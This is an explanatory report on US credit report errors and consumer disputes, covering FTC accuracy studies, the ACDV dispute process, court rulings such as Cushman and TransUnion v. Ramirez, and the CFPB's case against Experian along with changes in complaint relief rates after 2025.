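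Turner and colleagues use similar arithmetic to defend the bureaus. If ten lenders each get 1 per cent of their customers' records wrong, close to 10 per cent of people will have an error in the combined file, even if the bureau adds no mistakes of its own. The share of people with an error would rise if bureaus collected more data, and fall if two bureaus merged and left fewer reports to check, even if the records themselves were just as accurate as before. Errors per item are therefore a better measure of whether bureaus are improving. But they are a poor measure of how many people are harmed, because a lender turns down a person rather than a single item in the file.

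Real errors also cluster rather than occurring independently. The people who filed disputes in the FTC study challenged an average of about six items each, often the same debt on two or three reports. Clustering means that a given number of errors affects fewer people but affects each of them more.

Errors are also more common in certain kinds of file. In the FTC's data, 22 per cent of Black participants and 11 per cent of white participants had an error whose correction changed a score. White participants averaged 0.72 debts in collection per report, and all other participants averaged 2.57. The FTC suggests that this difference explains the racial gap, since many of the errors involve collections, but it cautions that the study was too small to settle the question and was not designed to do so. The gap persisted after its economists allowed for credit score, age, education and income. Only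 133 of the participants were Black, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### What anyone has measured since

The newer figures come mostly from volunteers. Ejaz (2021), of the non-profit Consumer Reports, told a House committee that nearly 6,000 people had checked their reports in February and March that year. Of these, 34 per cent found an error, and 11 per cent found one in their account information, such as an account they didn't recognise. *Credit Checkup* (2024), Consumer Reports' repeat of the exercise, put the figures at 44 and 27 per cent.

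Reported account errors more than doubled in three years, but the increase may not be real. The two groups of volunteers were different people, recruited in part by different organisations, and nobody checked their claims with a lender or a bureau. Only 3,200 of the 4,300 people in the second group managed to get their reports, according to Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think*, so about a quarter could not look for errors.

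The measured error rate depends heavily on the method. In October 2023, Consumer Reports surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,087 adults, and 11 per cent of those who had ever checked their credit report said they had found an error. Four months later, the figure was 44 per cent among volunteers who went through their reports with a checklist. People will find more errors with a checklist than they remember from earlier checks, and the volunteers may have had more errors to find.

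Nobody appears to have repeated the national study. For its follow-up, published in January 2015, the FTC went back to 121 of the original participants instead of drawing a new sample, and it called this its sixth and final report on the subject. When Consumer Reports reviewed the evidence in 2024, the best national figures it could cite were still the FTC's from 2012.

The 1970 Act required bureaus to aim for maximum possible accuracy, but it did not require anyone to measure how close they came. The bureaus held the files and could have paid for a careful study at any time, but PERC's did not come out until 2011, after Congress had ordered the FTC to do its own study and the FTC had worked out how. Congress's order ran only until 2014, so anyone who wants to know today whether credit reports have become more accurate has to rely on interviews from about 2011.

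## Does disputing an error get it fixed?

In the FTC's 2012 study, a bureau changed at least one report for about four in five of the people who set out to dispute an error. Those people had a study associate to draft their letters. Someone who writes in alone doesn't have that help, and the bureaus receive a great many disputes. Experian typically processes more than a million a month, according to the CFPB's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), which opened the agency's lawsuit against the company. Experian denies breaking the law, and no court has ruled on whether the accusations are true. The complaint also describes in some detail how disputes are processed.

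### From a letter to a three-digit code

Suppose a man owed $2,000 on a credit card and the bank agreed to take $1,200 to close the account. A year later, his Experian report still shows the whole debt as unpaid. He can dispute the entry by post, phone or online, and attach the bank's settlement letter. The U.S. Code requires the bureau to consider all the relevant information he sends and to include all of it when notifying the bank.

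An Experian agent first decides whether the man's documents are conclusive enough to correct the entry on the spot. Experian settles a minority of disputes this way. For the rest, it sends the bank a one-page electronic form, the Automated Credit Dispute Verification (ACDV), through e-OSCAR, a web platform that the industry shares. The form contains the man's identifying details, the current entry, a three-digit code for the reason for the dispute and sometimes a short note. The agent can also attach the man's documents. The bank returns the form with a two-digit code telling the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry, and the two usually exchange nothing else.

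The CFPB alleges that a consumer's reason for disputing can get lost when Experian codes the dispute. If the man uses Experian's website, he has to pick his reason from a shorter list than the one the company uses for letters and calls. The list has no option for a settled debt, so the site tells people like him to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then converts that choice into a code for disputing the account's status, although e-OSCAR has a code for settled accounts. When people write or phone, the CFPB says, Experian often uses a code meaning that the consumer gave no specific reason, even when they gave one. Agents also sometimes leave out the documents, against the company's own policy. A bank employee who sees a vague query about status will probably check only the account screen, whereas the word "settled" might prompt them to look for a settlement letter.

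Experian replies that no law specifies how a bureau must code disputes or requires it to offer a website for them. Both points may be right, but a bureau must pass on all relevant information whatever codes it uses, and a consumer's statement that "I settled this" is surely relevant.

### What the bank has to check

In December 2000 Linda Johnson's husband filed for bankruptcy, and MBNA, a credit card bank, told her she now owed the balance of about $17,000 on a card account. She said she had only been an authorized user, someone who may spend on an account without being liable for the debt. She disputed the entry with all three bureaus. On the forms they sent to MBNA, Experian and Trans Union briefly gave her reason, while Equifax wrote only that she disputed the balance.

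MBNA's staff compared the name and address on the forms with the bank's computer record, saw a code there that listed her as responsible, and confirmed the debt. The record matched the entry because the bank had reported from its own records. The staff testified that they never looked at underlying documents such as account applications.

The Act requires a lender to "conduct an investigation," and in *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004) the Fourth Circuit held that this means a careful inquiry, as the word ordinarily does. The court rejected MBNA's argument that the Act doesn't say the investigation must be a good one, and it upheld the jury's award of $90,300. To decide whether a lender did enough, a jury weighs the cost of checking against the harm that a wrong entry could do. MBNA also argued that a longer search would have been pointless because it had thrown away Johnson's application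 after five years. The court answered that the bank could then have told the bureaus that it couldn't verify the debt, and they would have had to delete or change the entry.

A lender must now also act on that answer. The Fourth Circuit (2025) explained in a later opinion that if a lender cannot verify an item after a reasonable investigation, it must itself correct, delete or block the item.

Consumers cannot sue a lender for supplying false information, because the Act lets only government agencies enforce the rule against it. They can sue over a poor investigation, but the lender's duty to investigate begins when a credit bureau forwards the dispute. Complaining only to the lender does not trigger that duty.

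Lenders and debt collectors have also argued, as the bureaus did in Sessa, that the Act doesn't cover disputes about legal questions. Shelby Roberts disputed a $791 charge from a former landlord, who she said had invented damage to her apartment after she refused to move out early. A trial judge dismissed her claim against the debt collector, but the Fourth Circuit revived it in 2025 in *Roberts v. Carter-Young*, according to Boltz. The court applied the Second Circuit's "objectively and readily verifiable" test to the collector's investigation. The Eleventh Circuit had reached the same standard in 2024 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025). The duty to investigate still excludes complex legal questions and matters of judgment (*Fourth Circuit Issues Ruling on Furnishers Duty to Investigate Legal Disputes*, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2025), so a collector doesn't have to settle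 a dispute over an apartment's condition as a court would.

The test can still cover many errors. A federal judge in Illinois allowed a case to proceed in which a woman's card issuer had credited back her late fees and interest, but her credit report kept showing a growing balance. The three bureaus called this a legal disagreement about the card contract. She said they could have found the mistake by reading her statements and doing "simple arithmetic". The judge agreed that her complaint was about checkable facts, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

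### What the bureau has to add

Courts have had to decide whether a bureau can stop investigating once the lender confirms an entry. The leading case began before e-OSCAR, when bureau clerks phoned the lenders.

In 1993 somebody took out three credit cards in the name of Jennifer Cushman, a college student, and ran up about $2,400. She learned of it from a bill collector the next year and told Trans Union that the cards were fraudulent. A clerk called American Express and Chase and asked whether the name, address and Social Security number in their records matched the ones on her report. They matched, because the thief had used her details. Trans Union kept both entries. It couldn't reach Citibank, so it deleted that entry, then restored it the following April after Citibank confirmed it. Cushman wrote again, offering to sign sworn statements, and Trans Union repeated the check with the same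 result.

In *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp.* (1997), the Third Circuit held that a credit bureau's reinvestigation of a disputed item must be more than "merely parroting information" received from others. Trans Union paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected ten investigations an hour, or 75 cents' worth of labor each. The trial judge thought that was enough and ruled for Trans Union without letting the jury decide, but the appeals court reversed. How much more a bureau must do depends on whether it has reason to doubt the source, and on how the cost of checking compares with the harm a mistake could cause.

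"Parroting" is now the standard word for the main complaint against the bureaus. In the National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit*, NCLC attorney Ariel Nelson compares the dispute system to "a judge who always rules for the defendants."

The CFPB sued Experian over the practice on 7 January 2025. It alleges that Experian routinely forwards the form and adopts the lender's answer, even when it has good reason to doubt it. According to the complaint, Experian gives no weight to the bankruptcy case numbers or settlement agreements that consumers send. Sometimes its own file already shows the bankruptcy. Some of the lenders' answers are impossible, such as an overdue amount larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment dated a month after the borrower had paid off the loan. The complaint says Experian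 sometimes uses preset rules to edit such an answer until it looks consistent, without asking the lender what went wrong. It also says Experian doesn't check bankruptcy court records, though it could do so cheaply.

### Experian's answer

Experian (2025) called the lawsuit "completely without merit" on the day the CFPB filed it, and said that the company investigates every dispute thoroughly. Experian makes a more interesting legal argument in its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Complaint* (2025).

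Experian argues that courts across the country have accepted the ACDV process as a reasonable way to reinvestigate, partly because anything more thorough would cost an enormous amount across the credit system. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit excused Equifax for relying on the lender Discover, which had wrongly confirmed a missed payment, because Equifax had found Discover to be a reliable source. The same court had said in an earlier case that bureaus "are not tribunals". Experian adds that the CFPB had inspected its dispute handling for a decade without objecting to the forms, and had recently praised automated processing for saving time and money.

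Its other main argument is that the CFPB investigated for more than three years without identifying a single wrong entry that these practices caused.

The judge accepted part of this in May 2025, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial CFPB win in credit reporting case* (2025). She threw out two claims that the practices were "unfair" under a separate consumer protection law, because the CFPB had only speculated that the practices led to inaccurate reports. But she kept the claims under the FCRA. A consumer who sues has to show that the report was inaccurate, but she held that a public agency enforcing the Act can sue over the procedures themselves without showing this. So if a bureau handles a dispute carelessly and the entry happens to be right, only a regulator is likely to do anything about it.

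Two months after suing Experian, the CFPB, under a new acting director, asked to pause the case, but the judge refused, according to the chronology in Law360's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The agency dropped six other credit reporting cases but, Goodwin notes, kept this one. The two sides then spent months arguing over whether the CFPB had sued too late. They had agreed to pause the filing deadline, but the agreement named Experian's parent company instead of the subsidiary that the CFPB sued. The judge dismissed the case for this reason in August 2025 but allowed the CFPB to refile, then rejected the same defense in October after the CFPB had rewritten its complaint. The new complaint again accuses Experian of relying too heavily on lenders, according to the CFPB's running history of the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. In January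 2026 the judge struck out some of Experian's defenses, and the parties were still gathering evidence.

The CFPB's case lacks a single proven error. This weakens the case, but less than it might seem, because the credit bureau and the lender hold nearly all the records that would show an error, and the CFPB can request them now.

The pandemic, which Experian blames, is a weaker explanation for the most measurable failures. The CFPB alleges that Experian sent more than 2 million disputes to lenders after the five-day deadline between January 2018 and October 2021. It also alleges that between February 2019 and February 2020 the company deleted more than 100,000 disputed entries because it hadn't finished investigating them in time. The first period began two years before the pandemic, and the second ended before the pandemic closed many American offices. Experian says that it found and fixed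 most of these problems itself.

### The result letter

The bureau must send the consumer the result and a copy of the revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. If asked, it must also describe how it checked the entry and name any lender it contacted. If the entry stays, the consumer can add a statement of dispute, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps write it. If the bureau deletes the entry, the consumer can ask it to notify anyone who received the old report in the past six months, and any employer who received it in the past two years. This can help someone still waiting for a decision, but a lender that has already refused credit doesn't have to reconsider.

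The letters reporting the result of a dispute can be hard to follow. The CFPB quotes one kind of Experian letter that gives the outcome as "This item was either updated or deleted". Others say "Updated" above before and after pictures of the account that look the same. The man with the settled debt could get such a letter and not know whether his dispute had succeeded.

Ten years earlier, the FTC had recommended that bureaus improve these notices in its follow-up to the national accuracy study. For the follow-up, it went back to 121 people who still had an unresolved dispute. It reported that 37 of them now accepted that the entry was right, while 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong. Of those 84, 42 planned to give up, 38 planned to keep disputing, and four hadn't decided.

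No independent party checked whether the 84 were right. Nearly a third of the group changed their minds, which suggests that the bureaus refuse some disputes for good reason. But a bureau can't tell someone who gave up from someone who realized they were mistaken, because both stop sending letters.

### Deleted entries that come back

A bureau may not put a deleted item back unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. The bureau must tell the consumer within five business days of putting it back. It also needs reasonable procedures to stop deleted items from reappearing.

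However, a lender may delete a disputed account from its reporting and then sell the debt to a collection firm, which reports it again under its own name. The CFPB says that Experian's safeguards stop only the original lender from reporting the debt again, and that Experian could recognize the debt by comparing the original creditor, the balance and the date of the first missed payment. Experian says that "reinsertion" has only ever meant the same lender reporting the same account again. But the statute restricts putting back "information" and requires a certificate from whoever furnishes it, so the CFPB's reading is more natural. The CFPB's claim that reinserting debts this way is unfair was its only unfairness claim to survive the May 2025 ruling.

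It is harder to say how often deleted entries return. The FTC's follow-up found two cases among the people whose reports had changed, about 1 per cent. But that group was small, and even 1 per cent of the disputes Experian processes would affect many people.

### Half a minute per item

In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items, according to ProPublica (2026). That is about 222,000 items per worker a year, or roughly 890 per working day, which leaves 32 seconds per item in an eight-hour day.

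Nobody worked at that speed. Software deals with many items before a person sees them, and the figures don't separate those from the rest. TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not say how many. At the time of Cushman's case, Trans Union's clerks had six minutes for each investigation, and the Third Circuit doubted that this was enough for hers. Giving every item six minutes in 2021 would have taken about 1,900 full-time workers, and giving each an hour would have taken about 19,000.

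Consumers can dispute errors for free, so the bureau pays for the investigation, and its paying customers would hardly notice if it spent less. This helps explain why a bureau would rather ask the lender to have its own staff investigate, and then accept the answer.

### Disputes in bulk

People can also use free disputes to try to remove true entries. Because a bureau must delete what it cannot verify, a borrower with genuine bad debts has little to lose by disputing all of them several times. Credit-repair firms charge people to do this for them. The 100,000 entries that Experian allegedly deleted without finishing its checks must have included some accurate ones.

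The bureaus say that credit-repair firms now account for much of their work. Experian told the CFPB in 2025 that the vast majority of recent complaints filed through the agency were illegitimate. Experian has an interest in that conclusion, but a CFPB spokesperson has also said the complaint system is inundated by bots and credit-repair firms. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, argues that this takes time away from people with real errors, which is hard to deny given how few workers there are. In early 2026 the CFPB added three notices that people must click through before filing a complaint, warning that a bureau may ignore it if they haven't disputed the entry with the bureau first.

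A third party may complain to the CFPB on a consumer's behalf if it has permission and discloses its role. The bureaus look for signs of undisclosed third-party involvement, but both the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods were too broad and screened out legitimate concerns.

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, seems to have been one of those people. Her report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and once through the CFPB, and all three bureaus said they had verified that the debt was hers. In December 2025 she tried again by certified mail, enclosing a letter from the loan's account manager saying she wasn't responsible for it. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January.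 TransUnion told ProPublica, speaking generally, that it cannot change an entry without "sufficient documentation and clear instruction from the consumer".

Credit-repair firms often have customers with real errors in their reports, so even knowing for certain who wrote a letter would be a poor way to tell whether the entry is wrong. The loan manager's letter is enough to settle that, whoever mailed it. But someone would have had to read it or call the loan company, which costs more than sending a postcard.

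### What a dispute can settle

Cushman eventually wrote to the card companies herself. A Citibank employee compared her handwriting with the signature on the application and concluded that the application was fraudulent, and the other two companies soon agreed. Trans Union had missed the fraud in two reinvestigations because its clerks only compared the lenders' records with its own. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Arkansas man, had a similar experience when ten years of mortgage payments disappeared from his file and he couldn't refinance his home. Wells Fargo, which handled the mortgage, apologized and promised to investigate after a ProPublica reporter got in touch.

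Disputes work well for facts like these, which a document can settle, if the person reviewing the document isn't merely defending the original record. They help much less in cases like Mary Reyes's dispute with Citibank, where the bureau had no document that could settle the matter. The bureaus' critics underrate that difficulty. An independent arbitrator might do better, but the Act does not provide one.

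The dispute process also deals with one person's entry at a time. A lender that finds a mistake has to correct it at the other nationwide bureaus too, but the dispute rules don't require a bureau to look for the same mistake in other people's files. According to the CFPB, during the second half of 2020 Experian's software rejected corrections from lenders trying to remove people wrongly listed as joint users of an account. The consumer and the lender agreed that the entry was wrong, but Experian's agents, who reviewed the disputes by hand, left the joint status in more than 1,700 files.

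## What makes credit bureaus comply?

For most of the Act's history, no federal agency could inspect a credit bureau. The FTC investigated companies it suspected of violations, then sued or settled with them, and consumers could bring their own lawsuits. The CFPB began regular inspections in 2012. In February 2025, a new acting director ordered the CFPB to stop nearly all its work. The three big bureaus were in different legal positions then, so comparing their later behavior helps show which kind of pressure works.

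### One case at a time

At first, the FTC could order a company to obey the Act, but it couldn't seek a fine for a first offense.

In 1991 a contractor for TRW, whose credit bureau later became Experian, went to Norwich, Vermont, to copy the names of people who had not paid their property tax. The contractor copied the wrong list, and TRW reported more than a thousand people as delinquent even though they had paid. That December TRW settled with the FTC and a group of states over its wider failings, and promised better procedures for keeping one person's records out of another's file.

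In 1996 Congress let the FTC seek penalties of up to $2,500 for each knowing violation that was part of a pattern. In 2000 the three bureaus paid a total of $2.5 million because people who phoned about their reports had gotten busy signals and long waits.

States can also enforce the Act, and one of their settlements changed more than most federal cases did. In 2015 the bureaus agreed with New York, and then with 31 other states, to stop reporting court judgments and tax liens unless the record included a name, an address, and either a date of birth or a Social Security number. When the change took effect in July 2017, nearly all civil judgments and about half of the tax liens disappeared from credit reports. The bureaus had been matching those records on too little information for decades. Deborah Wilson had lost her lawsuit over the same practice in 2000, but the new rule would not have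 helped her because it did not bind tenant-screening firms.

### Inspections

The CFPB can examine any firm that earns more than $7 million a year from consumer reporting, even if it doesn't suspect the firm of anything. Inspectors can ask for the firm's manuals and data and tell it to fix what is wrong. In a 2017 summary, the CFPB reported that some bureaus had not been regularly testing whether their finished reports were accurate, and that they started after inspectors told them to. No consumer could have won that change in court, because nobody outside the companies knew the tests were missing.

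Inspections have drawbacks. The findings are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the inspectors were. A company can also cite a clean inspection later to defend its practices, as Experian has done with its dispute forms.

The CFPB also sues. It has brought a dozen enforcement actions against consumer reporting companies since 2015, by ProPublica's count. The FTC can still bring cases, but it has no power to make routine inspections.

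### What a consumer can win

A consumer who proves that a bureau was negligent can recover her losses and her lawyer's fees. If the violation was wilful, she can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving the amount of her loss, and the court can add punitive damages, which the Act does not cap. She must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself.

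The fees matter because few people would pay a lawyer to pursue a $1,000 claim. The fixed sum matters most in a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. If a bureau wilfully mistreats 8,000 people in the same way, it owes between $800,000 and $8 million before punitive damages, and the class doesn't have to prove each person's loss.

Private lawyers have sometimes won far more money than regulators. After Equifax's 2022 coding error, the class action settled for $100 million. New York settled over the same error for $725,000, or about $10 for each of the more than 75,000 New Yorkers affected. According to Goodwin, Equifax also agreed in the New York settlement to review its procedures for making technical changes that could affect scores.

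Consumers can't sue over every violation. The Act bars private lawsuits over a lender's false reporting, and most courts hold that a 2003 amendment also ended them over missing adverse action notices. So if a lender refuses someone because of a credit report and never tells her that was the reason, only a government agency is likely to act, and she may not know she has anything to complain about.

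### When is a violation wilful?

The Supreme Court answered this question in Safeco v. Burr (2007). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to notify a customer when it increases the customer's price because of a credit report. Safeco, an insurer, sent no notices to new applicants because it thought it could not "increase" a price it had never charged them.

Consumers sued for the fixed sums. The Court held that a violation is wilful if it is knowing or reckless, meaning that the company runs an unjustifiably high risk of breaking the law. It rejected Safeco's argument that only knowing violations count. The Court also held that an insurer's first price can count as an increase if the applicant would have paid less had the insurer ignored her credit report.

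Safeco won anyway, because the Court found that the company's reading of the Act, though wrong, was "not objectively unreasonable". The wording was unclear, no appeals court had ruled on it, and the FTC had issued no authoritative guidance. So a company that misreads the Act in a plausible way pays nothing under the wilful provisions.

A company's defense that the law was unclear gets weaker each time a court or regulator explains what a provision means. When the CFPB withdraws guidance, as it did in 2025, companies can use that defense more easily. The effect may be small, because courts disagree about how much weight agency guidance carries here.

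### The terrorist-list alerts

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car with his wife. His TransUnion report carried an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told him the dealership would not sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car in her own name.

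Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file the next day. The copy he received left out the alert. TransUnion then told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but did not include the summary of legal rights that the Act requires. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

TransUnion was still comparing only names when Ramirez went to buy his car, six months after the Third Circuit ruled against it in Sandra Cortez's case.

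He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people who had received a similar letter in the first seven months of 2011. The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to follow reasonable procedures, to disclose the whole file and to include the summary of rights. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit cut the punitive damages to four times the statutory damages, which reduced the total to about $40 million.

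In June 2021, in TransUnion v. Ramirez, the Supreme Court threw out most of this by five votes to four. Federal courts can hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm, and the majority held that Congress cannot remove this requirement by giving people a right to sue. To decide what counts as concrete, Justice Kavanaugh looked for a similar harm that courts had traditionally recognized. He chose defamation, in which a false statement damages a person's reputation once somebody else reads it.

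The two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the class members to businesses during the seven months. They had standing, the right to sue in federal court, on the main claim about careless procedures. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but no business had seen it. Kavanaugh compared their position to that of someone insulted in a letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. On the two claims about the mailings, only Ramirez had standing, because there was no evidence that anyone else had opened theirs.

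The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their alerts at any time. The majority answered that a risk of future harm can justify a court order to prevent it, but not damages, unless the risk itself caused a separate harm. Most of the class had not shown that they knew about the alerts. Justice Kagan, in dissent, asked why it was speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell one. Justice Thomas, also dissenting, observed that TransUnion could not confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

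The dissenters were right about how likely TransUnion was to send out a class member's report. It sent out reports on nearly 23 per cent of the class in seven months. At that rate, if everyone had the same chance, it would have sent out reports on well over half the class within two years.

After Ramirez, a consumer cannot win damages in federal court for a false entry that no lender has seen. Most courts have also held that the Act does not let consumers ask for a court order to remove it. She can dispute the entry if she finds it. She may also be able to sue in state court, where the federal limit on standing does not apply, though some states have similar limits. A regulator does not have to wait for a harmful report, as the May 2025 ruling in the Experian case confirmed.

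The ruling also makes class actions harder to bring, since lawyers now have to show whose reports went out. According to Public Citizen, the Ninth Circuit has required such proof before trial, even for unnamed class members. That case concerned Milliman, a company that sells people's medical histories to insurers.

### What the bureaus got in return

The 1970 Act forced bureaus to open their files to the people in them, and the bureaus feared that those people would use what they found to sue. So Congress gave the bureaus limited immunity. A consumer can't sue a bureau, lender or furnisher for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information she learned through the Act's disclosures, or from a user who refused her because of a report. She can still sue over false information supplied with malice or wilful intent to injure her.

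Both sides gave up less than it might seem. Consumers gave up defamation suits against bureaus, but those suits had usually failed before 1970. In exchange, they gained the right to see their files and to sue for carelessness under the Act. The bargain worked less well in areas where Congress barred private lawsuits altogether.

The bureaus also wanted one national set of rules, and in 1996 they got part of it. The Act generally lets states pass stricter laws, except on a list of subjects that includes the deadlines for reinvestigation, lenders' duties as furnishers, and some rules about what a report may contain. The list, which Congress made permanent in 2003, doesn't include the accuracy clause.

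The bureaus and the states are now fighting over what the list covers, mainly over medical debt. Goodwin counts sixteen states that have banned medical debts from credit reports. In 2022 the CFPB said that the Act blocked only a narrow range of state laws. In October 2025, under new leadership, it said that the Act generally blocks state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. California's attorney general responded the next month by reminding bureaus that the state's ban was still in force. The courts will decide, because the CFPB's interpretation doesn't bind them.

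### Relief rates since 2019

When the CFPB forwards a complaint, the company must respond and label the outcome. "Closed with non-monetary relief" means the company did something for the consumer, usually by changing a report. "Closed with explanation" means it gave reasons for not doing so. A company can also send a complaint back with an "administrative response", for example because it suspects fraud or an undisclosed third party.

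According to the CFPB, the three bureaus reported giving relief in nearly 25 per cent of complaints in 2019 from people who said they had already disputed the error, but in less than 2 per cent in 2021. They had begun sending complaints back because they suspected that credit-repair firms were behind them. Consumers' Checkbook's *New Government Report* (2022) notes that more than half of the complaints did not get the review the law requires. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said that bureaus were even rejecting complaints that used sample wording provided by the CFPB and the FTC.

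The CFPB published these figures in January 2022 and later issued guidance on "shoddy investigation practices". That year, all three bureaus began addressing the consumer's concern in most of their responses, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). Relief rates eventually rose to about ten times their 2020 level.

In March 2026, ProPublica published an analysis of the CFPB's complaint data for the period after the agency's work stopped. Experian had given relief in nearly 20 per cent of complaints in 2024, but in less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had been fairly steady for several years but began to drop in the summer of 2025, and by October the company was giving relief about half as often as before.

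Equifax showed no similar fall. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it had signed a consent order, a binding settlement, with the CFPB. The agency had found that Equifax deferred too much to lenders when investigating disputes, improperly restored deleted items, and failed to explain its results properly. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty and agreed to improve its dispute website, stop relying on faulty information from lenders, and stop automatically dismissing repeat disputes. It got about a year to make many of these changes and must then comply for another five years.

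ProPublica found that the CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion in July 2024 but never filed it. TransUnion told investors in February 2025 that its talks with the agency had "paused" and that it could not say whether they would resume.

### Did oversight make the difference?

The comparison suggests that the bureaus look after consumers when a regulator is watching. But several other explanations are possible.

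A bureau's relief rate, the share of complaints it fixes, can fall because baseless complaints increase, even if the bureau works exactly as before. A bureau that fixes 100 of 500 complaints has a rate of 20 per cent. If complaints double the next year and all the new ones are baseless, it will fix 100 of 1,000 and its rate will fall to 10 per cent. Credit reporting complaints roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and peaked at more than 460,000 in October 2025, just when TransUnion's rate had halved. So volume could account for most of TransUnion's fall, although its rate had held up through several earlier years when complaints rose quickly.

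A rise in complaints can't explain Experian's fall from nearly 20 per cent to under 1 per cent. That would require about twenty times as many complaints, with all the additional ones baseless. Equifax's rate should also have fallen, because people can use the same form to complain about several companies at once.

The bureaus mostly blame credit-repair firms, and the CFPB adds people using AI tools, but extra complaints from either source should have affected all three companies. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel that it considers more appropriate. If so, its public relief rate fell partly because some complaints moved elsewhere, and nobody outside the company can see how many of the people who filed them got help. Experian didn't answer ProPublica's questions about the decline in its relief rate, and said it investigates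 "all legitimate" complaints.

The CFPB asks bureaus whether the person had already disputed the problem with them directly. Since 2024 Experian has said yes roughly nine times in ten, about as often as consumers have, so it can't easily defend itself by saying that most of these people skipped the proper procedure. Equifax and TransUnion have said yes in fewer than four cases in ten.

A more serious objection is that companies may use the labels differently. In June 2026 the CFPB said that companies had been using different definitions of "non-monetary relief", and that it could not rely on its complaint data to show consumers' experiences. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) adds that when companies chose the wrong label, they most often picked "explanation" for someone who had received relief. Experian could therefore have corrected many reports in 2025 without recording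 them as relief. But this would explain such a large drop in one year only if Experian had changed its labelling, and it has not said that it did. The CFPB also found that Experian was returning more complaints with administrative responses, which relabelling the same corrections would not explain.

According to the CFPB's June statement, the three bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. This further complicates ProPublica's story, because the number of people getting relief probably rose even as two bureaus gave it less often. Experian reported almost no relief, so nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. If each bureau received a third of the 5.1 million complaints about them, Equifax and TransUnion together gave relief in about six out of ten of theirs.

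That is a high proportion, but it may not mean that credit reports became more accurate, because a bureau can raise its relief rate by deleting whatever people complain about, including real debts. Nobody has checked how many of the 2.1 million changes were correct.

The timing fits the oversight explanation fairly well. Experian takes nearly the full 60 days it has to answer complaints, so it would have answered January's complaints in March, after the CFPB had stopped work. A yearly rate below 1 per cent would be almost impossible if even one month had stayed at the old level. TransUnion's decline began a few months after the CFPB dropped a lawsuit against it.

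But the CFPB was suing Experian throughout 2025, and Experian's rate fell the most. The lawsuit did not stop the decline and may even have contributed to it, if Experian's lawyers worried that correcting a report would look like an admission that the first investigation had been careless, though that is a guess. Equifax, by contrast, had already settled and had to show that it was complying. It may also have been the company most willing to change anyway, and its order did not mention complaints to the CFPB.

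Three companies are too few to separate these explanations. The better evidence is from 2022, when all three bureaus changed their behavior after a critical report, with no change in the law. Together with Experian's collapse, which neither volume nor third parties can explain, this makes it likely that bureaus put more effort into complaints when they expect a regulator to look at the results. This evidence doesn't show that credit reports became more accurate in 2022 or less accurate in 2025.

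### What the CFPB dropped and what it kept

Russell Vought, a White House official, became acting director in February 2025. Under Vought the CFPB froze investigations and dropped six lawsuits that involved credit reporting law. Only one was against a national bureau. It accused TransUnion and a former executive of deceptive practices, which TransUnion denied. The agency dropped all six in a way that prevents it from filing them again. It also ended an agreement that was meant to make TransUnion place and remove credit freezes promptly. (A freeze stops new lenders from seeing someone's file.)

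The CFPB kept its case against Experian. Victoria Dorfman, a senior legal adviser who joined the agency after representing Experian for years, has recused herself from the case.

The CFPB also moved to loosen its rules. It asked a court to strike down its own ban on medical debt in credit reports, and the court did so in July 2025. The next month the CFPB proposed raising the threshold for inspection from $7 million to $41 million in annual revenue from consumer reporting. It estimated that at least six companies would still be covered. Smaller background-check and tenant-screening firms would no longer face the threat of inspection, though they make the kind of matching errors that lost Wilson her apartment.

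Complaining to the CFPB about a credit bureau has become harder. Since February 2026, people have had to confirm that they disputed the error with the bureau more than 45 days earlier, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. When the agency asked for public comment on its complaint form, it received only three replies, all from trade associations. In June it announced that people who create an online account must verify an email address and a mobile number. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the agency offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no way of telling abuse from genuine complaints.

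Some checks on who is complaining are reasonable, given how many complaints the system receives. But in August the agency decided to stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, on the grounds that they are one-sided, according to *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026). It will also stop publishing its charts of the data. These changes do nothing to keep out fake complaints, and they will make work like ProPublica's harder.

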